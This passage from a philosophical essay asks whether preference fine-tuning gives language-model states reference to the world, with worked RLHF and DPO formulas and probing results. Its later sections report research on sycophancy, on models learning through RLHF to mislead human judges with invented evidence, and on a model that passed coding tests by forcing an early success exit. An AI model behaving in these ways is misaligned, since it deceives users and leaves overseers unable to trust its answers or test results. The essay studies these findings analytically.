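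This seriously limits the learning of communicative intents, which Bender and Koller use to define meaning. It is a smaller problem for the claim that text carries information about the world, because the sentence still conveys that one of the dogs is asleep. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot usually receives that along with the latest message.

### Harnad's objection to learning everything from others

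Most people know about enriched uranium only from reading or the news, and the journalists reporting on it may not have seen it either. Yet someone who worries that a government is stockpiling enriched uranium is worried about the metal itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example, along with quarks and ancient cities, to argue that an internal state can refer to something through a long chain of other people. Saul Kripke's theory of names also relies on chains that pass from speaker to speaker.

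In 2023 an anonymous correspondent put a similar argument to Harnad, comparing language models to blind people who learn about the visual world from people who can see. Harnad's answer in *Vector Grounding?* relies on his distinction between direct grounding, through recognising and handling things, and indirect grounding, through other words. A description can ground a new word only for someone who already has grounded words to understand it with. If those words were also grounded only by descriptions, the explanation would be circular. A model trained only on text has no directly grounded words to start from, so Harnad concludes that other people's words can't ground anything for it.

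On this argument, the man who worries about uranium can understand a description of it as a heavy metal because, unlike a language model, he has picked up metal spoons and felt that some things are heavier than others. Harnad explains blind people's knowledge of colour in the same way. He adds that definitions fail as a starting point because they are circular, not because they are incomplete, so a larger corpus wouldn't help. A robot that could recognise and handle enough objects might succeed.

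Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing how a state gets its meaning from whether it has meaning of its own. A girl depends on her chemistry teacher to learn about uranium, but once she has learned, her thoughts about it don't need an interpreter. They would still be about uranium if everyone else forgot the word. The letters that the ants traced in the sand, however, mean something only if someone interprets them. Showing that a model got everything it has from people therefore doesn't show that its states have only extrinsic meaning.

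The answer removes one reason for thinking that a model's states can't be about the world, but it doesn't show that they are. Everything in an encyclopedia also came from people, and its sentences still depend on readers for their meaning. The girl's case doesn't show that a system could depend on others for all its contents either, since she had plenty of her own experience before the lesson. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their blog post that a language model's complete dependence on people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

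Whether that difference is decisive depends on what grounding requires. Harnad's circle is a problem for a learner who has to understand new words through old ones. On the causal account, a model's states can carry information about greyhounds without the model first understanding a definition of "greyhound". The states are connected to greyhounds through the vet, who saw and handled the dogs, so the connection isn't a circle of words. Harnad could reply that this connection belongs to the vet and that the model has only inherited its effects. The fact that the model's states carry information about greyhounds can't settle the disagreement, because the vet's web page carries information about them too.

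### Ancestry and coupling

Cojocariu accepts that the causal chain is real but argues that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". A frog's detector stops firing when the fly goes away, whereas a trained model doesn't change when greyhounds do. He imagines settlers on Mars with a language model trained on Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" for a place where they would die without a spacesuit, while the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. The model would begin to change only after developers trained it on the settlers' text.

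The example shows that information from training can be out of date or about the wrong planet, but not that it is about nothing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth that someone has carried to Mars, which is still a map of Earth. People also think about ancient cities that no longer exist, even though nothing that happens to those cities now can alter their thoughts. A model's activations also depend on what people type, not only on its training. If a settler sees a dust storm and reports it to the model, the storm affects the activations through her report, although the model can't check whether the report is true.

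Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the first condition as the easiest part of their case. A table of how often pairs of words occur together meets it, because the table carries information about geography, but few people would say that its numbers refer to cities. The condition also does not identify what a state refers to, since the activation for "greyhound" carries information about vets' beliefs and word patterns as well as greyhounds' coats.

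## Preference fine-tuning and the standard of truth

To decide what the activation for "greyhound" refers to, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what information training kept it for carrying. Pretraining gives no obvious reason to think this information is about greyhounds' coats rather than vets' beliefs or word patterns, but in preference fine-tuning a judge can reject a response for being false. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) makes a similar exception in passing, describing many language models as confined to text in their inputs, outputs and training, apart from the signals they receive from human feedback.

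### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF begins with people comparing responses. Suppose developers repeatedly ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney". A rater sees one answer of each kind and picks the better one. Raters often disagree. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the about 40 contractors employed to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

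The raters can't judge every response that the model will produce during the rest of its training. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt x and a response y and gives a single number, the reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs, turns two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

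P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal and 90% if the first is higher by about 2.2. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

For each comparison, the reward model's loss is

L = − log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the rater preferred and y_l is the one that the rater rejected. If 9 out of 10 raters prefer "Canberra", the average loss is smallest when the reward model predicts a 90% preference for it. "Canberra" then leads by ln(0.9/0.1), which is ln 9, or about 2.20. If only 3 out of 10 raters prefer "Canberra", its lead is ln(3/7), or about −0.85, so "Sydney" has the higher reward.

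### From rewards to a new model

Developers next adjust the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. If they did only this, the model would do best by always giving whichever response the reward model scored highest. That is risky, because the reward model has learned from a limited set of responses and may give high scores to strange ones that no rater has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the probabilities of the model in training and π_ref for those of the starting model, training tries to maximise

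E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those responses. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The penalty weight β determines how much the average reward must rise to offset a given increase in divergence.

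This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. For two responses, Z(x) cancels, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(reward lead / β).

Suppose the penalty weight is 1 and the starting model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4. The odds in favour of "Canberra" are then 1.5. If 9 out of 10 raters prefer "Canberra", fine-tuning raises the odds to 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, a probability of about 0.93. If only 3 out of 10 prefer it, the odds fall to 1.5 × 3/7, or about 0.64, a probability of about 0.39.

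| Raters who prefer "Canberra" | Reward lead of "Canberra" | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 2.20 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 5 out of 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 out of 10 | −0.85 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Canberra is the capital in every row. Training improves the model's answer when most raters prefer the true one and worsens it when most prefer the false one. A larger penalty slows both changes. Real training only approximates these figures, because it adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other questions.

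### DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a reward model. Its inventors rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term with Z(x) disappears. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

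L_DPO = − log σ(β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and each comparison contributes a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's rises above its starting value. If 9 out of 10 raters prefer "Canberra", the average loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of about 0.93, as in RLHF. If all 10 prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so developers have to stop training before it gets there.

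The facts about Australia don't appear in either method's formulas, so they can affect training only through the choice of which response is y_w and which is y_l.

### The argument from accurate answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between a model's proximate function and its ultimate functions. The proximate function of a language model is to predict tokens, and whether it succeeds depends only on text. Its ultimate functions are what it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, and these may include describing the world accurately. The two philosophers argue that preference fine-tuning can create such functions. Their reasoning has five premises:

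1. Preference fine-tuning is a selection process. It strengthens internal states that help the model produce preferred responses, and weakens states that lead to rejected ones.
2. When judges prefer the more accurate response, which response wins depends on how the world is.
3. Some of the model's states help it produce winning responses because they carry information about the world.
4. A state that selection kept because it carries certain information has the function of carrying that information.
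5. A state that has this function, and that the model uses in producing its answers, refers to what the information is about.

Some states in a preference-tuned model therefore refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that if those states help cause the model's sentences, the sentences have intrinsic meaning too.

The fourth and fifth premises apply the general theory of content. The first and third also require fine-tuning to act on states that carry information about the world, not just on how the model phrases its answers. Only the second premise, which makes truth the standard of success, distinguishes this argument from any argument about pretraining.

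To isolate that premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a toy case. Developers take a model that already follows instructions and collect pairs of its responses. Judges rank each pair only by which response contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring style, politeness and length. DPO then makes the more accurate responses more probable. An internal state that distinguishes Canberra from Sydney as a seat of government helps the model produce higher-ranked responses, while a state that only makes its answers sound confident does not. If the first state persists through training because it carries information about the two cities, then carrying that information is its function.

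Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They split a model's long answers into separate claims, scored how truthful the claims were, and used the scores to choose a winner from each pair of answers for DPO. Their 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies than a standard chat model of the same size, and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions. One version of the method scored claims by checking them against reference text. Another used the model's own confidence, and this also reduced errors. The second version complicates the argument, because the researchers chose the winners without consulting any outside source. The model became more accurate because its confidence was already a good guide to the truth.

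### When the argument applies

Few chatbots have had training as pure as the toy case, so the argument depends on conditions that real training may not meet. One condition is that accuracy is among the norms that judges reward, which is a matter of degree. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore learned from judgements in which a false but helpful answer could beat a true but unhelpful one.

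Accuracy also has to affect the comparisons in the domain in question. Judges who compare answers about capital cities can give a state the function of tracking capitals, but their comparisons don't give a function to a separate state that the model uses only for questions about uranium. If the same state helps with both subjects, its function is less clear. It might be to track truth in general, or it might be to track capitals, in which case the state just happens to be useful elsewhere.

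Finally, judges have to be able to tell true answers from false ones. A judge who doesn't know that adult dogs have 42 teeth may choose at random between the answers 42 and 44. On average, the two answers then get equal rewards, as in the middle row of the table, and training doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the judge prefers 44 because it comes with a longer explanation, training favours both the longer explanation and the wrong number.

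### Why a false answer is not a counterexample

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, books and biographical details, which engineers call hallucination. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, these errors don't show that the models' states are not about the world, because a state can fail to perform its function and still have it, as a stopped heart does. If a fine-tuned model outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia", it has failed at something training selected it to do, so the answer is a misrepresentation. A model without that function could also produce a false sentence, but on their view the sentence would be false only by its readers' standards.

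*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), by contrast, holds that language models work in an anti-representationalist way, so that calling something true only expresses the model's commitment to it within a conversation. The paper finds hallucination consistent with this view. Since both views allow for hallucination, its occurrence isn't evidence for one over the other.

A state can also fail often and still have a function, as with the animal that flees from every rustling bush. But it must have succeeded often enough for its successes to explain why selection kept it. If a state never helped the model give a better answer about court cases, fine-tuning could not have given it the function of tracking them. Hallucination would then be evidence that the function is missing rather than that it failed. The false sentence is the same in both cases, so telling them apart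 requires looking at how the state developed.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Coelho Mollo and Millière count helpfulness and harmlessness, like honesty, as standards outside language. A recipe for bread is helpful only if the bread rises, which depends on yeast and flour. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful partly because following them could cause an explosion. In both cases, a state that carries information about the materials could help a model give the response raters prefer.

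The connection is weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness than for accuracy. A rater comparing two bread recipes usually doesn't bake either one. She picks the one that looks more likely to work, perhaps because it gives temperatures and warns about a common mistake. If she is an experienced baker, her choice depends on what happens to dough, but if she isn't, it may depend on what recipes usually look like. When judging harmlessness, a rater may also reject any response that contains instructions for a bomb, even if the instructions would never work. A state that detects dangerous-sounding requests would then do as well as one that carries information about explosives. Helpfulness and harmlessness can extend the argument to new subjects, but only where raters' choices depend on what would happen if someone followed the response.

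### Truth and what raters believe

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) restates the argument from fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give outputs "labelled as true", and so to align them with the state of the world. The weak point is the step from the label to the world, because a rater labels a sentence as true if she believes it. The bottom row of the table shows what happens when she and most of her colleagues are wrong.

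*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, turns this into a challenge to the whole argument. It accepts teleosemantics as the test but argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement about selection history. It concludes that fine-tuning redirects representation toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of outputs. On this view, a state that helps a model name Canberra as Australia's capital has the function of tracking what people believe the capital is, and it has worked correctly if it produces "Sydney" for raters who believe Sydney is the capital.

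A variation on the Canberra example supports the objection by showing that the facts affect the trained model only through the raters' choices. If the capital moved to Sydney overnight, before the raters heard the news, they would make the same choices and training would produce the same model. If the capital stayed in Canberra but the raters' beliefs about it changed, training would produce a different model.

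The reply is that the facts often explain the raters' beliefs. In 1904, the Australian parliament chose Dalgety as the site of the capital, and four years later it chose the Canberra area instead. If it had kept to its first choice, maps and schoolbooks would name Dalgety, most raters would believe them, and fine-tuning would reward "Dalgety". The location of the capital therefore helps to explain why fine-tuning rewards "Canberra", even though it does so through what raters believe. Similarly, genes for eyes spread partly because eyes detect predators, even though detecting predators spreads those genes only by helping animals survive.

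This reply works only for beliefs that depend on the facts. No such fact explains why some raters prefer "Sydney". They probably believe that answer because Sydney is larger and more famous. Training uses all the comparisons together, so what matters is which kind of state does best over the whole set.

Suppose the raters all agree with one another on 100 questions and are right on 90 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would win 90 comparisons, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would win all 100, including ten wins that the facts don't explain. If a model has one state that tracks the true answer and another that tracks the answer the raters believe, training favours the second.

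The advantage disappears if the model can't predict the raters' mistakes. Suppose instead that each rater is wrong about a different ten questions, and that nothing in the prompt indicates who will judge the answer. The majority is then right on every question, and the model does best by giving the true answer. It is therefore more plausible that training selects for accuracy when mistakes are scattered, and for agreement with people when they are shared. Shared mistakes are also the easiest for a model to learn, because the people who hold them write about them, and that writing is in the model's training data.

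Even if the objection succeeds, the model's states are still about something outside language, namely people's beliefs. But this would not show that chatbots' sentences about dogs are about dogs. Many of the chatbots' errors would also count as correct by their own standard, as long as enough raters shared the mistake.

### What developers want raters for

Developers can reduce the gap between what annotators believe and what is true by how they use the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes roles that annotators might play. In one, they extend the designers' own beliefs or preferences to cases that the designers have no time to consider. If seven annotators choose "Sydney" and the designer knows better, she has no reason to defer to them. In another, their judgements serve as evidence, which may be about what a community believes. Annotators can provide evidence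 about a community either because they are good at detecting its beliefs or because they are a representative sample of it.

These roles lead to different standards even when the comparisons look the same. A developer who wants to know what Australians believe needs to keep a common mistake in the ratings, while one who wants accurate answers will look up the capital and correct the mistake. The second developer's intention alone doesn't give the model a function, since training changes the parameters only through the comparisons she finally uses. But if she regularly checks the ratings against reliable sources and removes the mistakes, then agreement with her, rather than with the original raters, explains which answers win. Her beliefs now depend more closely on the facts, which narrows the gap between agreement and truth but doesn't close it.

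### Borrowed standards

Cojocariu raises a different objection, which would apply even if the raters never made a mistake. A frog that can't detect flies goes hungry, so what it represents and what selects it are parts of the same world, and the frog deals with both through its body. A chatbot isn't affected by where Australia's parliament meets. Raters compare its words with what they know about the world and return a score. Cojocariu argues that the model's selection history therefore gets its connection with the world from the raters, and that RLHF selects for text that satisfies people who are themselves grounded.

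The example of a sniffer dog shows that reference isn't ruled out just because someone else sets the standard of success. The dog's handler hides explosives in one of several suitcases and gives the dog a treat when it sits down beside the right one. The dog has no interest in explosives, and the handler decides what counts as success based on what he knows about the suitcases. Yet the state that makes the dog sit down seems to be about explosives, or at least about their smell, and theories that allow learning to create functions can explain why. If the handler forgot where he had put the explosives and rewarded the wrong choices, the dog would learn something else, but this doesn't affect what a properly trained dog has learned.

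The dog does smell the suitcases, while the model receives only text. This part of Cojocariu's complaint is about how information reaches the model, so it returns to the dispute over causal ancestry and coupling. His point that someone else sets the standard adds less to the complaint than he suggests.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, raised a related worry about PID controllers, simple devices that keep something such as an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune these controllers until they behave well, so people judge their success too, and the controllers' internal states guide successful behaviour. If this is enough for content, then an oven's controller has states that represent temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that, since they don't think content requires a mind. Someone who finds it absurd will want a stricter theory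 of content, and will need to check whether the chatbot's states still have content under that theory.

The paper on inferentialism adds that people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, so there is no guarantee in principle that a model stays connected with the truth. This is correct, but few theories of content require such a guarantee. Frogs and schoolchildren don't have one either, since an experimenter can train a frog's visual system on pellets and a government can print false maps for schoolchildren. A selected function depends on what the training was actually like. Two models with identical designs could therefore refer to different things if one company's raters were careful and another's were not.

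### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, bears on the second premise because a sycophantic answer can be false and still please the person judging it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. In one test, the researchers asked factual questions and then challenged the answers by asking the chatbot whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, adding a user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer to the question reduced one model's accuracy by up to 27%.

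To find out whether human preferences were responsible, the researchers analysed about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They labelled the responses for features such as being well written or agreeing with the user's views, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred.

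The next experiment used prompts in which a user confidently stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Anthropic's preference model, which serves as the reward model in RLHF, rated a sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did so less often when the truthful response also explained why the user was wrong, but still almost half the time for the hardest misconceptions. Human judges also sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a correct one.

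The 95% figure doesn't show that judges disregard truth, because the bare corrections may have lost partly for being unhelpful. Corrections with better explanations did better, which suggests that judges value accuracy when they can recognise it. Preference training also isn't the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that a version of Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and that only some kinds of sycophancy increased afterwards. Still, the results show that raters depart from the truth in a systematic way, towards the user's stated opinion, which a model can easily use because it is in the prompt.

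Later events suggest that the problem depends on whose approval developers reward. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users too much. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A user rating an answer about her own plans is less likely to check it than a rater told to look for mistakes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic responses as higher quality. Much of this research concerned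 personal conflicts, where there may be no plain fact to get wrong, so it is better evidence about what people reward than about how they treat false statements.

### Learning to convince the judge

Sycophancy exploits what a judge already believes, but a model can also gain approval by making a wrong answer look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to do this. They trained models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The researchers already had the correct answers, so they could measure the models' accuracy and the judges' mistakes separately.

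After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. The models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to argue for them consistently. Some of their programs passed the judges' simple tests but failed more thorough ones, and were harder to read, which made errors harder to find.

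The models changed as they did because certain ways of writing led judges to approve. Accuracy can't explain the change, since it didn't improve. No one had asked for misleading answers. The developers of the reward could have described its purpose as accuracy, and the judges were trying to pick correct answers. If fine-tuning gave any state a new function in this experiment, that function was most likely to make an answer persuasive.

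Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the judges couldn't reliably detect accuracy, so their argument never applied to these tasks. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on judges being able to detect accuracy, which becomes harder as models improve. A rater can tell whether a chatbot has named the right capital, but she will find it harder to judge a long proof or a thousand lines of code, and developers most want models to get better at tasks like these.

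### Letting a program check the answer

Developers increasingly use rewards that don't depend on anyone's impression of a response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response and assigns a reward, such as 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a mathematics problem, the program may compare the model's final answer with a stored solution. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

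The formula for the best model stays the same, except that the program's verdict replaces the learned reward. In the Canberra example, the correct answer now scores 1 point higher than the wrong one. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds of "Canberra" rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, a probability of about 0.80. With a weight of 0.1, the probability exceeds 0.999. The result no longer depends on how many raters think the capital is Sydney or how well the model argues for it.

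*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics, programming and similar problems with automatic rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. No judge took part in the training, so a judge's approval can't explain the improvement.

For Coelho Mollo and Millière's purposes, though, the standard the program checks against is crucial. To check "Canberra", the program needs a stored answer that a person wrote. If that person believed the capital was Sydney, the program would reward "Sydney" every time, which is worse than using ten raters, three of whom know the truth. For facts about cities or dogs, verifiable rewards therefore replace many people's beliefs with those of one person, who may have had more time to check.

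A program can judge responses independently of what anyone believes if it works out the result itself. It can multiply 17 by 24 and get 408 even if everyone who reads the problem expects 398, or run a piece of code and check whether the list comes out sorted. In these cases truth, or something very close to it, decides which response wins. But multiplication isn't about things one could encounter in the world, such as dogs, and many philosophers doubt that numbers are things of that kind. Running code comes closer, since what a computer does is an event outside the text. If a model's states were selected for predicting those events, there would be a good case that the model refers to them. This would ground some of what it says about programs, but not what it says about greyhounds.

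Programs also check only what their programmers thought to check. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in training at OpenAI that found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. In one case, it made the program exit with a success signal before all the tests had run. Incorrect code could therefore pass the checker, just as incorrect answers had won raters' approval.

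Even a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that training selected for truth. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family with several kinds of reward. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 29.1 percentage points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 with random rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families didn't show the same benefit from such rewards. The researchers attribute much of Qwen's improvement to its reasoning by writing computer code, which it had learned to do in pretraining and did more often during this training, whatever the reward was.

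A random reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. If training with random rewards keeps a state, the reason therefore can't be the information the state carries about the right answer, even if that information is there and the model gets more problems right. Comparing training with correct rewards to training with random ones shows how much of the improvement depends on the rewards being better than random. For Qwen, this was only 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain. In the toy case, if a model improved at naming capitals when judges chose the true answers but not when they chose at random, we would have a much stronger reason to think the facts about capitals explain what training kept.

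## What preference fine-tuning changes inside a model

If a model names more capitals correctly after judges reward true answers, something in it has changed, but the score doesn't show what. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires that fine-tuning keep or strengthen internal states because of the information those states carry about the world. Their toy case illustrates this premise but doesn't test it. Researchers can test at least part of it by examining the same model before and after fine-tuning.

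### What one update does

Fine-tuning directly changes a model's parameters, not its activations, so it can keep or discard an internal state only indirectly. It keeps a state if the new parameters still produce and use that kind of activation.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B, and the log-odds of A are

w·s + v·c.

Here s is 1 if some internal state favours A as the true answer and −1 if it favours B, while c is 1 if A sounds more confident and −1 if B does. The parameters w and v determine how much truth and confidence affect the choice. Differentiating the DPO loss shows that the first comparison changes w by

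Δw = ½·η·β·s if the judge prefers A, and −½·η·β·s if the judge prefers B,

where η is the size of the training steps. With η at 0.1 and β at 1, w rises by 0.05 if the state favoured the winning answer and falls by 0.05 if it favoured the losing one. The same rule applies to v and confidence. If the state favours the true answer 90% of the time, and confidence has nothing to do with truth, the average first change depends on what the judges reward:

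| Judges choose | Average change in w | Average change in v |
|---|---|---|
| the true answer | +0.04 | 0 |
| the more confident answer | 0 | +0.05 |
| the less confident answer | 0 | −0.05 |
| at random | 0 | 0 |

The same procedure can therefore make a model rely on a state more, less or as much as before. The top row is the only case in which the model comes to rely more on the state that carries information about the truth.

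A real update also changes the parameters in earlier layers that produce s. The gradient they receive through s is proportional to w, so they aren't trained to improve s if later layers ignore it. But w can still start to rise from zero, because its own gradient doesn't depend on its current value. Fine-tuning can therefore begin to use a state that pretraining produced but later layers ignored, which usually takes less training than building a new one.

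RLHF and DPO differ when a model already answers a question correctly. In RLHF, the model generates its own responses during training, and each update depends on whether a response earned more or less reward than expected for that prompt. If every response to a question about Australia's capital says "Canberra" and earns the same reward, the reward provides no signal for changing the model. DPO still updates the model in this case, because its loss starts at the same value however confident the model already is.

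### Grindrod's objection

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks preference fine-tuning is too minor to play the role Coelho Mollo and Millière give it. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, he argues that it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" determined whether a model has intentionality (the property of being about something). Pretraining accounts for most of what makes language models impressive. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-3 improved on earlier fine-tuned models across a range of language tasks, and people who used it as a chatbot could see how capable it was. Grindrod agrees with the sceptics that predicting words doesn't give a model's states the function of tracking the world. He concludes that theories of mental content are the wrong tool for language models and turns to theories of linguistic meaning instead.

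Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he conflates the question of why language models perform so well with the question of whether their states refer to anything. Many simple organisms have states that are about their surroundings, while a complex system could produce impressive output without any such states. So preference fine-tuning might add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard of correctness that depends on the world.

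This is a good reply to the claim that grounding must come from whatever makes a model impressive, but Grindrod doesn't quite make that claim. He says explicitly that he isn't requiring a certain level of performance for meaning. He argues that people only started asking whether language models mean anything because of their performance, so it would be strange for the answer to depend on a procedure that contributes so little to that performance. But the reason people ask a question needn't determine its answer. A sniffer dog's nose took millions of years to evolve, and training the dog to sit beside explosives takes a tiny fraction of that time, yet it is the training that gives a state in the dog the function of signalling explosives.

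The dog example also suggests a stronger version of the objection. Before its training, the dog could smell explosives but had no reason to sit down beside them, so training connected an old ability to a new action. A base model, by contrast, may already have a state that carries information about Australia's capital and may already use it to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". If the state did the same job before fine-tuning, it is hard to see what fine-tuning added. Either pretraining had already made the state about Canberra, or the state was only about words, and it is unclear why rewarding the same answer would make it about a city.

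Treating grounding and capability as separate questions doesn't answer the stronger objection. That objection is about what a single state does, and it would apply even if fine-tuning doubled the model's test scores.

### Kept or merely left alone

Someone who accepts Yetman's account of representation would say that fine-tuning made no difference to whether this state represents something. His conditions concern the information a state carries and how the system uses it, not why the state persisted. If a state in the base model meets them, it is already a representation, and fine-tuning can at most change what the model does with it.

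Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires that a model's training history matter, and a theory Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 shows how it could. On his theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it, which may differ from the effect that explains why it first spread. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, but selection maintains a swallow's wing feathers because they help it fly. In the same way, a state that arose in pretraining because it helped predict words might persist through fine-tuning because it helps the model give true answers, and so gain a new function without changing.

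That answers the stronger objection in principle, but only if fine-tuning maintains the state. In animals, mutations keep damaging traits that selection doesn't protect. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations often have degenerate eyes, because fish with damaged eyes do as well there as any others. So if a trait that takes a lot of resources to build stays intact for long enough, selection has probably maintained it. But a network's parameters stay the same until an update changes them, even when they aren't needed, so a state can survive fine-tuning just because no update disturbed it.

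The penalty for moving away from the starting model favours the model's old probabilities whether or not the answers are true. A state that survives because of this penalty has been maintained for keeping the model similar to the starting model, which wouldn't give the state the function of tracking capitals.

The comparisons would maintain a state if they counteracted damage to it. A model uses many of the same parameters for different subjects, so an update from a question about bread may slightly weaken the state that helps with capitals. If the model then starts to answer "Sydney", and training on judges' preference for "Canberra" moves the parameters back, the state persists partly because it carries information about the capital. Such corrections are plausible in real fine-tuning, where updates from thousands of prompts change shared parameters. They are less likely when training is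 short or changes little, and for subjects that the comparisons rarely mention.

### Where facts and truth signals are

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions that developers had trained further. To find where a model stores facts, they used pairs of true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false sentence, replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from the true sentence, and measured how far this moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Editing activations to test what a model's output depends on is called a causal intervention. They repeated it at every layer and word to map where the replacement changed the answer most.

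The maps for the base and fully trained Llama models were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. Activations from the base model also worked when the researchers inserted them into the fully trained model. Activations from the fully trained model often failed in the base model, which suggests that later training added new ways of representing facts while the old ones still worked.

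Du and colleagues then computed a truth direction, the difference between a model's average activations for true statements and for false ones. This direction can serve as a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations, here whether a statement is true. On statements about which country a city is in, the base model's probe classified the fully trained model's activations correctly 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the fully trained model's own probe. The two probes' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the fully trained model's activations also changed its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding its own direction.

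The refusal direction changed much more than the truth direction. When the researchers added the fully trained Llama model's own refusal direction to its activations, it refused all the harmless requests they tried. When they added the base model's direction instead, it refused only 8%. Later training can therefore produce a substantially different direction when developers want a new behaviour, but it didn't do so for truth.

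These results support the stronger objection's starting point, that the truth direction was already in the base model and could affect its answers. They don't show whether later training maintained the direction or left it alone, since both would produce the same similarity. They also can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, because they compare a base model with the result of all its later training. The study includes an intermediate Llama model, but it came from a different project and isn't an earlier stage of Meta's final model.

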